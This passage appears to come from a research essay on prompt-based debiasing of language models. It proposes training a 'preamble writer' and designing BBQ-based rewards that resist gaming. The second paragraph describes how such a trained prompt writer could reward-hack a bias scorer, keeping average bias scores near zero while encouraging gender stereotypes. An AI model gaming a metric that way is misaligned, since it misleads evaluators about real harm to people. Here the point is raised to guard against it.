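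Results for handwritten prompts may understate what trained prompts can do. In Chand and colleagues' experiments, instructions reduced stereotyping in only 45% of runs, about what random changes would achieve, but seven of the ten models had not been trained to follow instructions. Small changes in wording also matter. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (2025), one model's score on BBQ items with a clear context fell from 79% to 60% when researchers reworded a question asking models to detect prejudice. Training could search for wording that works, which is an argument for RLRE.

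That search would depend entirely on the scorer. A preamble writer trained on Skywork's scores could learn to encourage gender stereotypes while its average bias score stayed near zero. As with Adv-RM, a second reward model with the same preference wouldn't expose the problem.

Researchers could start with BBQ, which needs no reward model because its questions have known answers. They could train a preamble writer on an equal mix of questions that the context answers and questions that it doesn't, with 1 point for each correct reply. A preamble that made the model always answer "can't be determined" would earn only half the points, and so would one that made it answer correctly when the context was sufficient but never admit doubt. The training could cover gender and race and leave religion, age and disability for the test, which would show whether any improvement carries over or comes at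 another group's expense. People would still have to judge open-ended answers, since a model can learn to pass a multiple-choice test without changing how it writes about anyone.
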